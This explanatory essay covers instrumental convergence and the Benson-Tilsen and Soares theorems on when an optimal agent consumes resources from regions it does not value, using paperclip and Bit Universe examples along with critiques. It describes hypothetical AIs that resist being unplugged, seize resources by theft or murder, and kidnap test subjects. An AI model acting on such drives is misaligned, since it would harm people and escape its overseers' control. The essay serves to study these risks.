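# Side effects of optimal policies: when an agent consumes resources it does not value

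## What does it mean to consume something one does not value?

Resource-driven side effects are changes that a goal-directed agent makes to parts of the world that are not part of its goal, because they supply energy, matter or other means of reaching it. The idea comes from artificial intelligence researchers, who use it to work out what a very capable machine would do to surroundings that its designers left out of its instructions. The reasoning is mostly ordinary economics and applies to any agent that picks the best available plan for a fixed goal.

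Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips. It has 10 units of energy, and each paperclip takes one unit to make. It can also cut down and burn a nearby forest, which would use 2 units of energy and produce 5. If the machine leaves the forest alone, it makes 10 paperclips; if it burns the forest first, it makes 13. The machine's goal gives trees no value, positive or negative, but the plan that makes the most paperclips destroys the forest.

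The numbers are made up, and the result depends on them. If felling the forest took 6 units of energy instead of 2, burning it would leave the machine with enough energy for only 9 paperclips, and the best plan would leave every tree standing. The machine places no value on trees in either version, so its best plan depends on whether burning the forest yields more energy than felling it uses.

### The terms

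An agent here is a system that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. This wording is close to that in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who said the system could run on neural nets, theorem provers or something else.

A utility function assigns a number to each state of the world, and the agent tries to make that number as large as possible. For the paperclip machine, the number is the count of paperclips. A utility function can also represent competing goals. A robot that should play both chess and checkers has to weigh one game against the other whenever it acts, and its utility function sets the weights.

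Omohundro takes the expected utility theorem from economics to mean that an agent must act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, or else leave itself open to losses that bring it nothing it values. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives round in circles, using up time and energy without ever ending up better off by their own standards. The theorem doesn't limit what the utility function may reward, so an agent can be consistent in this sense and still care only about paperclips.

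An optimal policy (or strategy) is a plan of action that scores at least as high on the agent's utility function as any other plan the agent could carry out. In symbols, $\pi^*$ is optimal when $U(\pi^*) \ge U(\pi)$ for every available plan $\pi$, where $U(\pi)$ is the utility of the world that results from $\pi$. Several plans can tie, and then the goal alone does not determine which of them the agent follows. So the claim that *some* optimal policy burns the forest is much weaker than the claim that *every* optimal policy burns it.

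An agent is indifferent to a part of the world when its utility is the same whatever state that part is in. For the forest this means

$$U(\text{forest standing}, n \text{ paperclips}) = U(\text{forest burned}, n \text{ paperclips})$$

for every number $n$. The equation compares two worlds with the same number of paperclips in them, and that is easy to overlook. In everyday speech a person who is indifferent to a forest walks past it. The technical sense carries no such implication, because burning the forest changes $n$.

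A thing has final value for an agent when the agent's utility function rewards it directly, and instrumental value when it matters only as a means to something else. Paperclips have final value for the machine, while the wood has instrumental value as fuel. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares turned these notions into theorems in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They treat whatever an agent does in a region it is indifferent to as purely instrumental, done only to gain resources for use elsewhere. A region is a part of the modelled world with its own state, in which the agent can act separately. A resource is anything the agent can hold that makes further actions possible, including energy, matter, machines and techniques.

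Finally, a side effect is a change to the world that the agent's goal neither rewards nor penalizes. The loss of the forest is a side effect even though the machine burned it deliberately, as a step in its plan. Whether a change is a side effect depends on what the goal contains, not on whether the agent foresaw the damage.

### Damage that pays

Accidents are side effects too. Suppose a cleaning robot crosses a room and knocks over a vase that stands on its shortest route. The vase is not part of the robot's goal, just as trees are not part of the other machine's goal, but the robot does not use the vase as a resource.

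We can tell the two cases apart by asking how the agent's best achievable score would change if the damaged thing had never been there. The robot would clean just as well without the vase, but the paperclip machine's best total would drop from 13 to 10 without the forest.

The difference affects how the damage can be prevented. Walking round the vase takes the robot perhaps a second, so even a slight reason to avoid breakages is enough. If the machine spares the forest, it makes 3 fewer paperclips, so its reason to do so must outweigh all 3. Better control of its arms helps the robot avoid breaking the vase if clumsiness was the problem, but greater skill can make things worse for the forest. The machine that needed 6 units to fell the trees left them alone, while an improved machine that needs only 2 burns them.

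Some deliberate harm falls on the same side of this line as the vase. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning games against good players. The robot can't win any more games if someone unplugs it, so its best plan includes stopping the person who keeps trying to do so, and its utility function puts no negative weight on murder. The robot benefits from this person's absence, and would have lost nothing if the person had never existed. An agent that consumes a resource, by contrast, needs that resource to exist.

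### The informal argument

People made the argument in words well before anyone wrote down a model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite a speculation by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, which they take from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. Minsky imagined that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof faster. The goal is purely mathematical, but the search runs on hardware, which takes matter and energy.

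Omohundro (2008) gave the general form in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. This definition does not involve feelings. The relevant drive here is to acquire resources, which his talk lists as space, time, free energy and matter.

Omohundro also uses the chess robot to illustrate this drive. The robot needs computers to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so getting more computing power and money become subgoals. These could easily lead it to break into other people's computers and rob banks. When others hold the resources, Omohundro expects such systems to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". A robot whose utility function counts only chess wins would choose among these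 methods only by how much each brings in. He also expects such systems to hurry, because they can use resources for longer if they take them early, and rivals can no longer take them.

Most goals require resources, and an agent with more resources can usually reach a better outcome. A utility function that leaves out some part of the world does not penalize damage there, so the best plan takes resources from that part whenever doing so increases utility. Much of the later disagreement is about how much the qualifications ("most", "usually", "whenever doing so increases utility") limit the argument.

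In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined Omohundro's claim into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a broad range of intelligent agents with many different final goals are likely to pursue the same few instrumental goals. The paperclip machine comes from his best-known illustration, the "paperclip maximizer", a powerful AI system told to make paperclips and clever enough to fool people, amass resources and eventually turn as much matter as it can into paperclips.

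An agent could do harm even while pursuing a goal that almost everyone would applaud. Soares suggested in 2015 that a highly capable system directed to cure cancer might kidnap human test subjects, or spread robotic laboratories across the planet at the expense of the biosphere, because its instructions leave out nearly everything else that people care about.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expressed this idea in 2008 when he wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. In a later version, as quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) in a response, Yudkowsky wrote that a paperclip maximizer doesn't hate you, but leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. An opportunity cost is what one gives up by passing over the alternative, which in the case of the forest was 3 paperclips.

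### The early replies

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had particular objectors in mind when they built their models.

Mark Waser, an AI researcher, replied to Omohundro in 2008 that cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals too. Waser (2014) restates the point in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, arguing that any intelligence with adequate foresight will realise that disregarding others works only briefly before they retaliate. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman asked in 2010 what would restrain an AI too powerful for people to threaten. Waser's answer is that many diverse minds do better than a single immense one, so sociability eventually wins whether or not anyone can make threats.

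J. Storrs Hall had made a similar argument in his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. He expected powerful AI systems to behave ethically in order to gain from trade and from comparative advantage, the benefit two parties get when each concentrates on the work it gives up least to do.

According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the physicist Frank Tipler holds that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will simply leave humanity alone. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, Tipler (2015) says AI's future lies away from the Earth, because the Sun will one day engulf the planet and AIs, unlike human bodies, are adapted to living elsewhere.

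These replies reject different parts of the argument. Waser and Hall can accept that the machine has a use for what people own, but they hold that it will get more by bargaining with the owners than by robbing them. Tipler claims that the machine will already have so much that what people own won't be worth taking.

### What a toy model can settle

A toy model is a small invented world with so few rules that one can prove which plan is best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer a general model of a world divided into separate regions and a specific one called the Bit Universe, in which an agent burns bits for energy and uses that energy to flip other bits.

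A formal model improves on the verbal argument by turning every hedge into an explicit assumption. It has to specify what the agent's utility depends on, which actions the agent can take, and what resources each action uses and yields. We can then remove one assumption at a time and see whether the conclusion still follows. This makes the dispute with Tipler much more definite. If the best plan spares some region, either the utility function rewards sparing it or taking its resources would bring no net gain, and anyone who expects the agent to leave the region alone has to show which of these holds. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of the work, gives the same condition, saying that such agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided that the resources are worth more than those used to extract them.

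We can use theorems about optimal policies to predict the outcome of an agent's behaviour without predicting each action. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use chess to answer the objection that nobody can prove anything useful about a mind far better than a human one because its behaviour would be inherently unpredictable. A weak player who faces a very strong program cannot predict its next move, but can predict with great confidence how the game will end. Similarly, a theorem can show that a forest will be gone without showing the order in which the trees will be cut down.

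A theorem about an invented world cannot, however, establish facts about the real one. Engineers would have to work out how much energy the machine must use to fell a forest. Whether anyone will build a machine that maximises a fixed utility function at all depends on technology and the people who develop it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this. They claim to have shown Omohundro and Bostrom correct only to the extent that simple models apply to reality, and they warn that readers who already found the argument obvious will find the theorems trivial.

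The assumption that the agent finds the best plan needs the most scrutiny. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that literally maximising expected utility is intractable in any realistic environment, and that an agent capable of it would have to be more or less omniscient. Practical programs rely on heuristics and approximations. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are confident that a sufficiently powerful approximate maximiser would very likely strip the same regions of resources as a perfect one if it could figure out how. That seems plausible, but it is their judgement rather than a consequence of the theorems. They also concede that their model is not suited to working out what conditions would lead a limited agent to start behaving this way.

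## When must an optimal agent take from a region it does not care about?

The paperclip machine burned its forest because the fuel let it make three more paperclips. A general result requires a model of the world that allows any number of regions, resources and goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares developed one from an idea of Benya Fallenstein's, and MIRI announced it in November 2015. Each proof takes only a few lines because the definitions already contain most of the argument.

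### The region model

The world consists of $n$ regions. Region $i$ is always in one of finitely many states, and $s_i$ stands for its current state. Time passes in steps. At each step the agent picks one action $a_i$ for every region, and a fixed rule, the transition function $T_i$, turns the action and the current state into the next state:

$$s_i^{t+1} = T_i(a_i^t, s_i^t)$$

This rule includes nothing from any other region. The paperclip machine example needs only two regions, a workshop and a forest. The workshop's state is the number of finished paperclips and the amount of wire left, and the forest is either standing or burned.

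The agent also holds a pool of resources, $R^t$, made up of separate items, so 10 units of energy are ten items. At each step, it can allocate each item to one region or leave it unallocated. The agent's available actions in a region depend on the items it has allocated there. For example, a machine that sends no energy to the workshop can't bend any wire. Halting is available in every region and needs no resources.

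A second rule, the resource transition function $T_i^R$, determines which items come back from a region after the step. The next pool contains everything that comes back plus everything the agent left unallocated:

$$R^{t+1} = \Big(R^t \setminus \bigcup_i R_i^t\Big) \cup \bigcup_i T_i^R(R_i^t, a_i^t, s_i^t)$$

Here $R_i^t$ is the agent's allocation to region $i$ at step $t$. The pool is the only connection between regions, so what the machine does in the forest affects the workshop only by changing how much energy the machine can spend there.

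The pool can also include tools. A chainsaw, for example, lets the agent fell trees using fewer resources and returns to the pool after each use. Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat distant places similarly. The agent's actions there have no effect until it has obtained and spent the items that represent the means of getting there.

A strategy is a full list of actions and allocations that ends with the agent halting in every region. It is feasible if the agent always has the resources for the next action when the time comes. The utility function gives each region's state a score and adds the scores up:

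$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent follows a feasible strategy with the highest total utility, which depends only on the final state. An agent that ruins a region it values therefore loses no utility if it restores the region before halting. Indifference to region $i$ means that $U_i$ is constant.

### Cheap and free lunches

An action is null if the agent gets back nothing beyond what it put in, so that $T_i^R(R_i, a_i, s_i) \subseteq R_i$. An action preserves resources if the agent gets back everything it put in, so that $T_i^R(R_i, a_i, s_i) \supseteq R_i$. An action can have either property, both, or neither.

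| One step in the forest | Agent puts in | Agent gets back | Null? | Preserves resources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean a ladder on a tree, then take it away | Ladder | Ladder | Yes | Yes |
| Fell a tree and leave it to rot | 1 unit of energy | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Saw a tree into timber | 1 unit of energy | Timber | No | No |
| Burn the forest for fuel | 2 units of energy | Those 2 units and 3 more | No | Yes |

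A cheap lunch is a course of action, confined to a single region, in which every step preserves resources and at least one step is non-null. Only the last row of the table qualifies. In that row, the agent borrows 2 units, gets them back and keeps a profit of 3. A free lunch is a cheap lunch for which the agent needs no resources from outside the region.

Even a cheap lunch can interfere with other work while the agent is borrowing resources for it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore call a cheap lunch compatible with an overall strategy if it borrows only resources that the strategy leaves unallocated or has already allocated to the same region.

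The paper's example of a cheap lunch is building solar panels, which take a lot of energy to produce and return it later. The example fits the formal definition only if each time step is long enough. Suppose a set of panels takes 100 units of energy to build and collects 50 units a year. If a step lasts one year, the agent puts in 100 units and gets back 50, so the step does not preserve resources and the project is not a cheap lunch. If a step lasts five years, the agent puts in 100 units and gets back 250, so the project is a cheap lunch. It is compatible with the rest of the agent's plan only if nothing else needs those 100 units during the five years. Once the panels are built, collecting their output is a free lunch with either step length, ignoring maintenance.

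### Why some best plan takes from the region

Lemma 1 applies when a feasible strategy takes only null actions in region $i$ and the region offers a cheap lunch compatible with that strategy. The agent can then add the lunch without changing what it does in any other region. If it is indifferent to region $i$, its score does not change.

To prove this, we check that the agent never runs short in the other regions. It starts with the same pool with or without the lunch. At the first step, the lunch uses only items that the other regions aren't using, and the agent gets all of them back because every step of a cheap lunch preserves resources. The original strategy got nothing new out of region $i$, since its actions there were null. So after one step, the agent with the lunch holds at least everything it would have held without it. The same argument applies to each later step. Every action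 in the other regions therefore stays available, those regions end up in the same final states, and region $i$ contributes the same amount to the total whatever has happened to it.

By Theorem 1, if the agent is indifferent to region $i$ and a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal strategy, then there is an optimal strategy with a non-null action in region $i$. Either the original strategy already has such an action, or we can add the lunch to it and, by Lemma 1, get another strategy with the same score. A free lunch borrows nothing, so it is compatible with every strategy, and the same conclusion holds whatever the agent wants in the other regions.

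Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that it may be very hard to rule out that an agent will take something from a region it is indifferent to. Doing so would require checking, at least, that no course of action in the region is a cheap lunch compatible with any optimal strategy. But the theorem itself is weak. If an optimal strategy leaves the region alone, it remains optimal even when another optimal strategy takes from the region, so an agent that always broke such ties in favour of sparing the region would still satisfy Theorem 1. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) writes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that such agents "don't mind" eating cheap lunches.

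### When every best plan does

Theorem 2 also requires that the agent have a use for the extra resources. Let $u$ be the highest combined score the agent can reach in the other regions if it gets nothing from region $i$. Suppose a plan $b$ for those regions scores more than $u$ but needs extra resources, and a cheap lunch in region $i$ is compatible with $b$ and provides those resources by the time they are needed. Then, if the agent is indifferent to region $i$, every optimal strategy contains a non-null action there.

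The proof compares two totals. Let $c$ be the constant score the agent gives region $i$. If it follows $b$ and takes the lunch, it scores $U(b) + c$. Now take any strategy $e$ with only null actions in region $i$. The agent gets nothing new from the region, so it could have left the items it sent there unallocated and done everything else in the same way. Its score in the other regions is therefore at most $u$, and

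$$U(e) \le u + c < U(b) + c$$

So $e$ is not optimal, whatever else it contains.

The paperclip machine has 10 units of energy and 20 lengths of wire, and each paperclip uses one of each. Burning the forest uses 2 units of energy and yields 5.

1. At the first step the machine sends 8 units to the workshop and 2 to the forest. It makes 8 paperclips and gets 5 units back.
2. At the second step it spends those 5 units on 5 more paperclips.
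3. At the third step it halts with 13 paperclips.

Without the forest, the agent can achieve at most $u = 10$. The workshop plan achieves 13 but needs 3 extra units at the second step, and the forest supplies exactly that many. All the conditions hold, so every optimal strategy takes something from the forest.

The answer depends on the amount of wire and the cost of felling. The third column of the table gives the machine's best total if it leaves the forest alone, and the fourth gives its best total if it burns the forest.

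| Energy in / energy back | Lengths of wire | Forest spared | Forest burned | What the optimal plans do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 5 | 20 | 10 | 13 | All burn it |
| 2 / 5 | 11 | 10 | 11 | All burn it |
| 2 / 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Some burn it, some don't |
| 6 / 5 | 20 | 10 | 9 | None burns it |

In the third row the machine runs out of wire before it runs out of energy, so the extra fuel is useless to it. Theorem 2 no longer applies, because no plan for the workshop makes more than 10 paperclips, but Theorem 1 still does. The machine can make 8 paperclips, lend the other 2 units to the forest fire, get them back and make the last 2 paperclips a step later. This plan still ends with 10 paperclips, so it is optimal too.

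The gap between "may take" and "must take" is the gap between $\ge$ and $>$. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general version. If one set of available policies contains another, and the old policies keep their values and cost no more than before, then

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi) \quad \text{whenever } \Pi_1 \subseteq \Pi_2$$

More options never lower the best achievable score, but they raise it only if one of the new options is better than all the old ones. Otherwise the score stays the same. Information works the same way. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that, in formal models, the value of information is never negative, and it is zero if knowing it would not change any decision.

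Theorem 2 gives a sufficient condition, but an agent can also have good reason to take from a region that offers no cheap lunch. Suppose the machine can't burn the trees for fuel but can use 4 of its 10 units of energy to cut timber for a press that makes two paperclips from each unit. The machine never recovers the 4 units, so this is not a cheap lunch. But the press makes 12 paperclips from the remaining 6 units, so every optimal plan includes felling the trees. The multi-year solar project is another example.

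In general, whether an optimal agent must take from the region depends on how the best total over all strategies compares with the best total over strategies that use only null actions in the region. The first total can't be lower, because leaving the region alone is always an option. If it is higher, every optimal strategy takes something from the region. If the two are equal, at least one optimal strategy takes nothing. A useful cheap lunch is an easy way to show that the first total is higher.

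### How much is "something"?

The amount the agent takes may be very small. An action is non-null as soon as the agent gets back a single item that it did not put in. In the second row of the table, the machine has wire for only one more paperclip than its own energy can make. If it could get that one extra unit of energy by gathering dead branches, a plan that did only this would be optimal. Theorem 2 would still hold, even though the machine cut down no trees.

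The definitions don't require the region to change. The transition function $T_i$ determines what happens to the region, the resource function $T_i^R$ determines what the agent gets from it, and the model doesn't require any relation between the two. For example, an agent that collects sunlight that would otherwise fall on bare rock takes a non-null action but leaves the rock unchanged.

An optimal agent may also damage a region without gaining resources from it. An agent that fells a tree and leaves it to rot does real damage with a null action. Or suppose burning the forest takes 6 units of energy and returns 5, and the machine has only 9 lengths of wire. It can burn the forest at a loss, have 9 units left, and still make its 9 paperclips. This plan is optimal, although no theorem about cheap lunches covers it, because an indifferent agent with energy to spare has no reason to prefer leaving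 the forest alone to burning it.

So Theorems 1 and 2 don't prove that the agent ruins anything, or that it takes everything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe their argument in stronger terms, as showing that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources" under very general assumptions. One of Thorstad's main complaints about the model is the gap between taking something and taking enough to disempower humanity.

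### What carries the result

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) objects that the model makes substantial assumptions about the agent's surroundings, such as discrete regions with particular rules for how resources generate more resources, and so gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. The objection is fair, but the proofs depend on some of these assumptions much more than others, so it is useful to identify which.

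Additive utility is stronger than it needs to be. The proofs only require that the state of region $i$ makes no difference to the total, whatever states the other regions are in. The agent's scores for the other regions could interact in any way at all. What would break the argument is a goal that ties the two places together, such as a wish for paperclips hanging from living trees. The machine would then not be indifferent to the forest in the first place. (A further theorem covers agents that care about the region a little.)

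It matters more that utility depends only on the final state, because this means the agent loses nothing by waiting. The machine in the example finishes its last 5 paperclips a step late without losing any utility. If its goal counted only paperclips finished at the first step, it would put all 10 units into the workshop at once and have no use for fuel that arrived later.

Lemma 1 relies on the regions being independent, so that the other regions end up in the same states as before. If smoke from the forest corroded the wire, adding the lunch would change what happened in the workshop, and the machine might end up with fewer paperclips. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that real physics has no built-in boundaries between regions.

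They also concede that their agent is not part of the world it acts on. No region contains the agent's hardware, so taking resources can never damage the agent. They write that they could patch this by adding region states in which the agent permanently loses every action that has any effect, as a stand-in for death, but they call such fixes somewhat ad hoc. With this patch, the regions would also no longer be independent.

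Mark Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, objects to a combination of three simplifications: the agent knows everything about the world, it owns resources without being made of any, and its resources never decay. He thinks each is harmless alone but that together they produce the wrong answer. A real machine would depend on a power station, the people who run it, and a worldwide trade in spare parts. Its parts would keep breaking, and it would know only roughly what it depended on. If it misjudged this, it could destroy something it needed to survive, so Neyer expects it to be gentle with its surroundings.

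The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to the essay that a sufficiently capable system could solve most of these problems. He thought the argument worked against the system suddenly killing everyone, but not against it gradually replacing people with automation. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, wrote that the machine would soon stop relying on chips made by humans.

Theorem 2 is about regions that the agent can exploit without harming itself, so Neyer's objection doesn't refute it. But the objection does give a reason to think that there are fewer such regions than the model suggests when a machine still depends on human industry. If Ngo and Hobson are right, the number of such regions grows as the machine becomes more self-sufficient.

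The model has no second player who can change tactics, so people in a region can resist only in ways the modeller writes into the region's rules. If they defend the forest so well that the agent uses 6 units to get 5, taking from it is unprofitable and the defence has worked. The theorems allow for such resistance, but they assume that a profitable course of action remains after the people in the region have done what they can. Retaliation elsewhere, such as sabotage in the workshop, can't be handled this way, because the agent's actions in one region would then affect another by a route other than the pool. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that acquiring real resources may take time, change the environment and provoke responses, and that an honest evaluation has to count all of this. Bostrom expects strategic considerations between powerful agents to complicate the picture in ways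 that nobody fully understands yet.

Extraction must also cause the agent no permanent loss. The definition of a cheap lunch ensures this, since the agent gets back everything it borrows. The pool has a similar property, since unallocated items last forever and need no storage or guarding. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can therefore write that resources are never detrimental, because an agent with more than it can use leaves the surplus unallocated. Neyer answers that more possessions mean more things to monitor and maintain. He imagines an AI that keeps planning to extract gas from an empty hole in the ground because a cheap sensor has failed. We can model this upkeep as energy that the agent spends and doesn't get back. If looking after the burned land took 4 units, the machine's net gain of 3 would become a net loss of 1, and it would do better to leave the forest standing.

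Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that extracting resources from the real Earth clearly yields more than it uses. They cite estimates that a square metre of land receives on the order of $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on an average square metre stores on the order of $10^8$ joules of chemical energy, or roughly ten days' worth of that sunlight. These are gross amounts, and whether extraction yields a surplus depends on how much is left after subtracting the resources used to collect the energy. Their better evidence is that people have long gained a surplus from the Earth's resources. If people can do this with human tools, a more capable agent presumably could too. Bostrom points out that less capable agents may find that acquiring more resources isn't worth what they would have to give up.

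Finally, the agent must still want something that more resources could help it get. Giving it a modest goal may not remove this condition. Bostrom considers an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. In the region model it would have nothing left to do, since the rules contain no chance and the agent knows the final state. A real agent could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly and that every paperclip met the specification. Suppose it is 99% sure, and each round of checking finds and fixes nine-tenths of the remaining errors. One round takes it to 99.9%, the next to 99.99%, and it never reaches 100%. Each round adds less than the last, but an agent that maximises expected utility will keep checking, and keep acquiring resources for more checks, as long as it gives up nothing it values and has no better action available. It could therefore use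 the forest as fuel for more checks, although a machine that had only run out of wire would have left the forest alone.

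## When does it use up the whole region?

Theorem 2 would hold even if the agent gathered only a few dead branches from the region. To show that it takes everything, we need to know how much the region yields and how much the agent could use. Benson-Tilsen and Soares specify both quantities in the Bit Universe, a small version of the region model in which energy is the only resource. They prove that an agent with enough uses for energy elsewhere burns all of a region it is indifferent to, or all but one bit of it.

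### The rules

Each region is a row of $m$ bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The states 0 and 1 stand for two ordered arrangements of a small part of the region, and X stands for disorder. At each time step the agent can do two things in every region:

- It can burn one bit that is 0 or 1. The agent gains one unit of energy and the bit becomes X permanently.
- It can flip one bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, if it has allocated at least one unit of energy to that region. The flip uses up one unit.

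The agent can do nothing with an X. As before, unspent energy stays in the pool and the agent decides when to halt. Its utility is the number of 1s in each region at the end, multiplied by that region's weight $w_i \ge 0$ and added up:

$$U = \sum_i w_i \times (\text{number of 1s in region } i)$$

Suppose that region $h$ has weight 0, so the agent is indifferent to it, and that every other region has a positive weight. The agent can then benefit from consuming some of $h$ without losing anything it values.

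It may seem odd to use a bit as fuel, but this rule has a basis in physics. In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard imagined a box of volume $V$ at temperature $T$ that contains a single gas molecule. Let the bit be 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. Someone who knows which half it is in can put a piston in the middle and let the molecule push the piston across the empty half. Parrondo (2023), in *Thermodynamics of Information*, gives the work this yields as

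$$W = \int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{kT}{V'}\,dV' = kT \ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Afterwards the molecule could be anywhere in the box, so the bit is now random. A 0 and a 1 yield the same amount. An X yields nothing because, as *The Hot Bit I* (2013) explains, nobody can expect to get useful work from the engine without information about where the molecule is.

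The energy requirement for a flip has no such basis. With ideal equipment, someone could let the gas expand out of the left half, gain $kT \ln 2$ of energy, and then use the same amount to compress it into the right half. This turns a 0 into a 1 with no net use of energy. An agent that could do this in the Bit Universe would set every bit it valued to 1 and would not need $h$ as fuel. So the agent needs energy only because the model requires it for flips and makes disorder permanent. Real machines waste energy on every operation, so requiring energy for flips is reasonable, but it is a modelling choice and the result depends on it.

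### Why at most one bit survives

Suppose that at least $m$ bits outside $h$ start as 0 and that the agent starts with no energy. Then every optimal strategy burns all the bits in $h$ or all but one. To prove this, suppose that some optimal strategy leaves two bits of $h$, $x_1$ and $x_2$, unburned. There are two possibilities for the bits outside $h$.

1. At least one of them, $y$, is still 0 at the end. Then the agent could have gone on a little longer, burned $x_1$ and used the energy to flip $y$ to 1. Its total would have been higher by the weight of $y$'s region, so the strategy was not optimal.
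2. None of them is still 0. At least $m$ of them started as 0, and the agent must have flipped or burned each one. Flipping $m$ bits takes $m$ units of energy, but the agent got at most $m-2$ units from $h$. It must therefore have burned at least one bit outside $h$. Call that bit $y$. The agent could have burned $x_1$ instead and had just as much energy. If $y$ was 1 when the agent burned it, the agent now has an extra 1. If $y$ was 0, the agent can burn $x_2$ as well and flip $y$ to 1. Either way its total goes up, so again the strategy was not optimal.

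The replacement in the second part may delay the agent, since it can burn only one bit of $h$ per step and may have to wait to burn $x_1$. The delay doesn't matter because only the final state counts.

The agent leaves at most one bit of $h$ unused, however large the region is. If $h$ has 1,000 bits, the agent uses up at least 999 of them.

The proof depends on the assumption about starting energy, though Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not state it. An agent that began with ten units of energy and had only ten zeros to flip could flip them all without touching $h$.

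They say the result holds for almost any starting configuration, but how close that is to true depends on the number of regions. Suppose each region has 10 bits, and each bit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1. The chance of getting the required 10 or more zeros outside $h$ is about 0.1% with two regions in total (every bit outside $h$ would have to start as 0), about 59% with three, about 98% with four, and above 99.9% with five. So the claim is fair for a world much larger than $h$, which is presumably the kind they mean.

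### The last bit

The "all but one" in the result comes from ties. Suppose all the regions outside $h$ have equal weight, $h$ has 10 bits, and there are 11 zeros outside it. The agent can burn all ten bits of $h$ to flip ten of the zeros, or it can burn nine bits of $h$ and the eleventh zero to flip the same ten. Both plans add ten 1s. Neither plan flips the eleventh zero, so the agent loses nothing by burning it instead of the last bit of $h$.

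A short calculation shows when such ties occur. Let $z$ be the number of zeros outside $h$, and suppose the agent burns $k$ bits of $h$ and $b$ of those zeros. It then has $k+b$ units of energy and $z-b$ zeros left to flip, so the number of 1s it adds cannot exceed either figure. The two figures add up to $z+k$ whatever $b$ is, so the smaller is at most half of that. If $z$ is at least $k$, the most it can add is

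$$\left\lfloor \frac{z+k}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. (Burning 1s outside $h$ doesn't help when the weights are equal, because each one the agent burns pays for at most one replacement.) If $z$ is smaller than $k$, the agent can add $z$ and no more. For a region $h$ of 10 bits, this gives:

| Zeros outside $h$ | Most 1s the agent can add | Bits of $h$ that optimal plans burn |
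|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Anything from 4 to 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 or 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 10 | 9 or 10 |
| 12 | 11 | 10 |
| 13 | 11 | 9 or 10 |

With ten or more zeros, the agent can spare a bit of $h$ only if spending all of $h$'s energy would leave an odd number of zeros. This exception is an artifact of counting in whole bits, so it offers little reassurance.

In the first row, by contrast, there are only four zeros outside $h$, so the agent needs four units of energy to turn everything it values into 1s. It has to get all four from $h$, since burning a bit anywhere else would leave it with one fewer 1. Every optimal plan therefore burns at least four bits of $h$. The other six don't affect the agent's total, so it is equally optimal to burn none, some or all of them and store the unused energy. The paperclip machine also had no use for more resources once it ran out of wire, but this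 agent must burn part of the region before it reaches that point.

Whether the agent must exhaust $h$ depends on how much energy its work elsewhere requires compared with how much $h$ contains. If the work requires less, the agent needs to take only that amount.

### A worked example

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no full numerical example of the indifferent case, so this example uses invented numbers. It has three regions of 10 bits, and the agent starts with no energy.

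| Region | Starting bits | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ | six 1s, four 0s | 0 |
| $a$ | ten 0s | 1 |
| $b$ | ten 0s | 3 |

The initial total is 0, because the only 1s are in the region that the agent doesn't value. One optimal plan runs as follows:

1. In each of steps 1 to 10, the agent burns one bit of $h$. In steps 1 to 5 it also burns one bit of $a$.
2. In each of steps 2 to 11, it uses one unit of energy to flip a bit of $b$. In steps 2 to 6 it also flips one of the bits of $a$ that it isn't going to burn.
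3. At step 12 it halts. It has burned 15 bits, used all 15 units of energy, and turned five bits of $a$ and all ten bits of $b$ into 1s. Its total is $5 \times 1 + 10 \times 3 = 35$.

No plan does better, because there are 20 zeros outside $h$ and $h$ can supply at most 10 units, so the formula above gives at most 15 ones. At most 10 of those ones can be in $b$, which leaves 5 for $a$.

We can now restrict the agent's access to $h$ and see what it loses.

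| Access to $h$ | Burned in $h$ | Burned in $a$ | 1s in $a$ | 1s in $b$ | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 35 |
| One bit off limits | 9 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 34 |
| None | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Leaving even one bit of $h$ unused lowers the total, so every optimal plan uses up all of $h$. Using the whole region raises the agent's total by 5, from 30 to 35.

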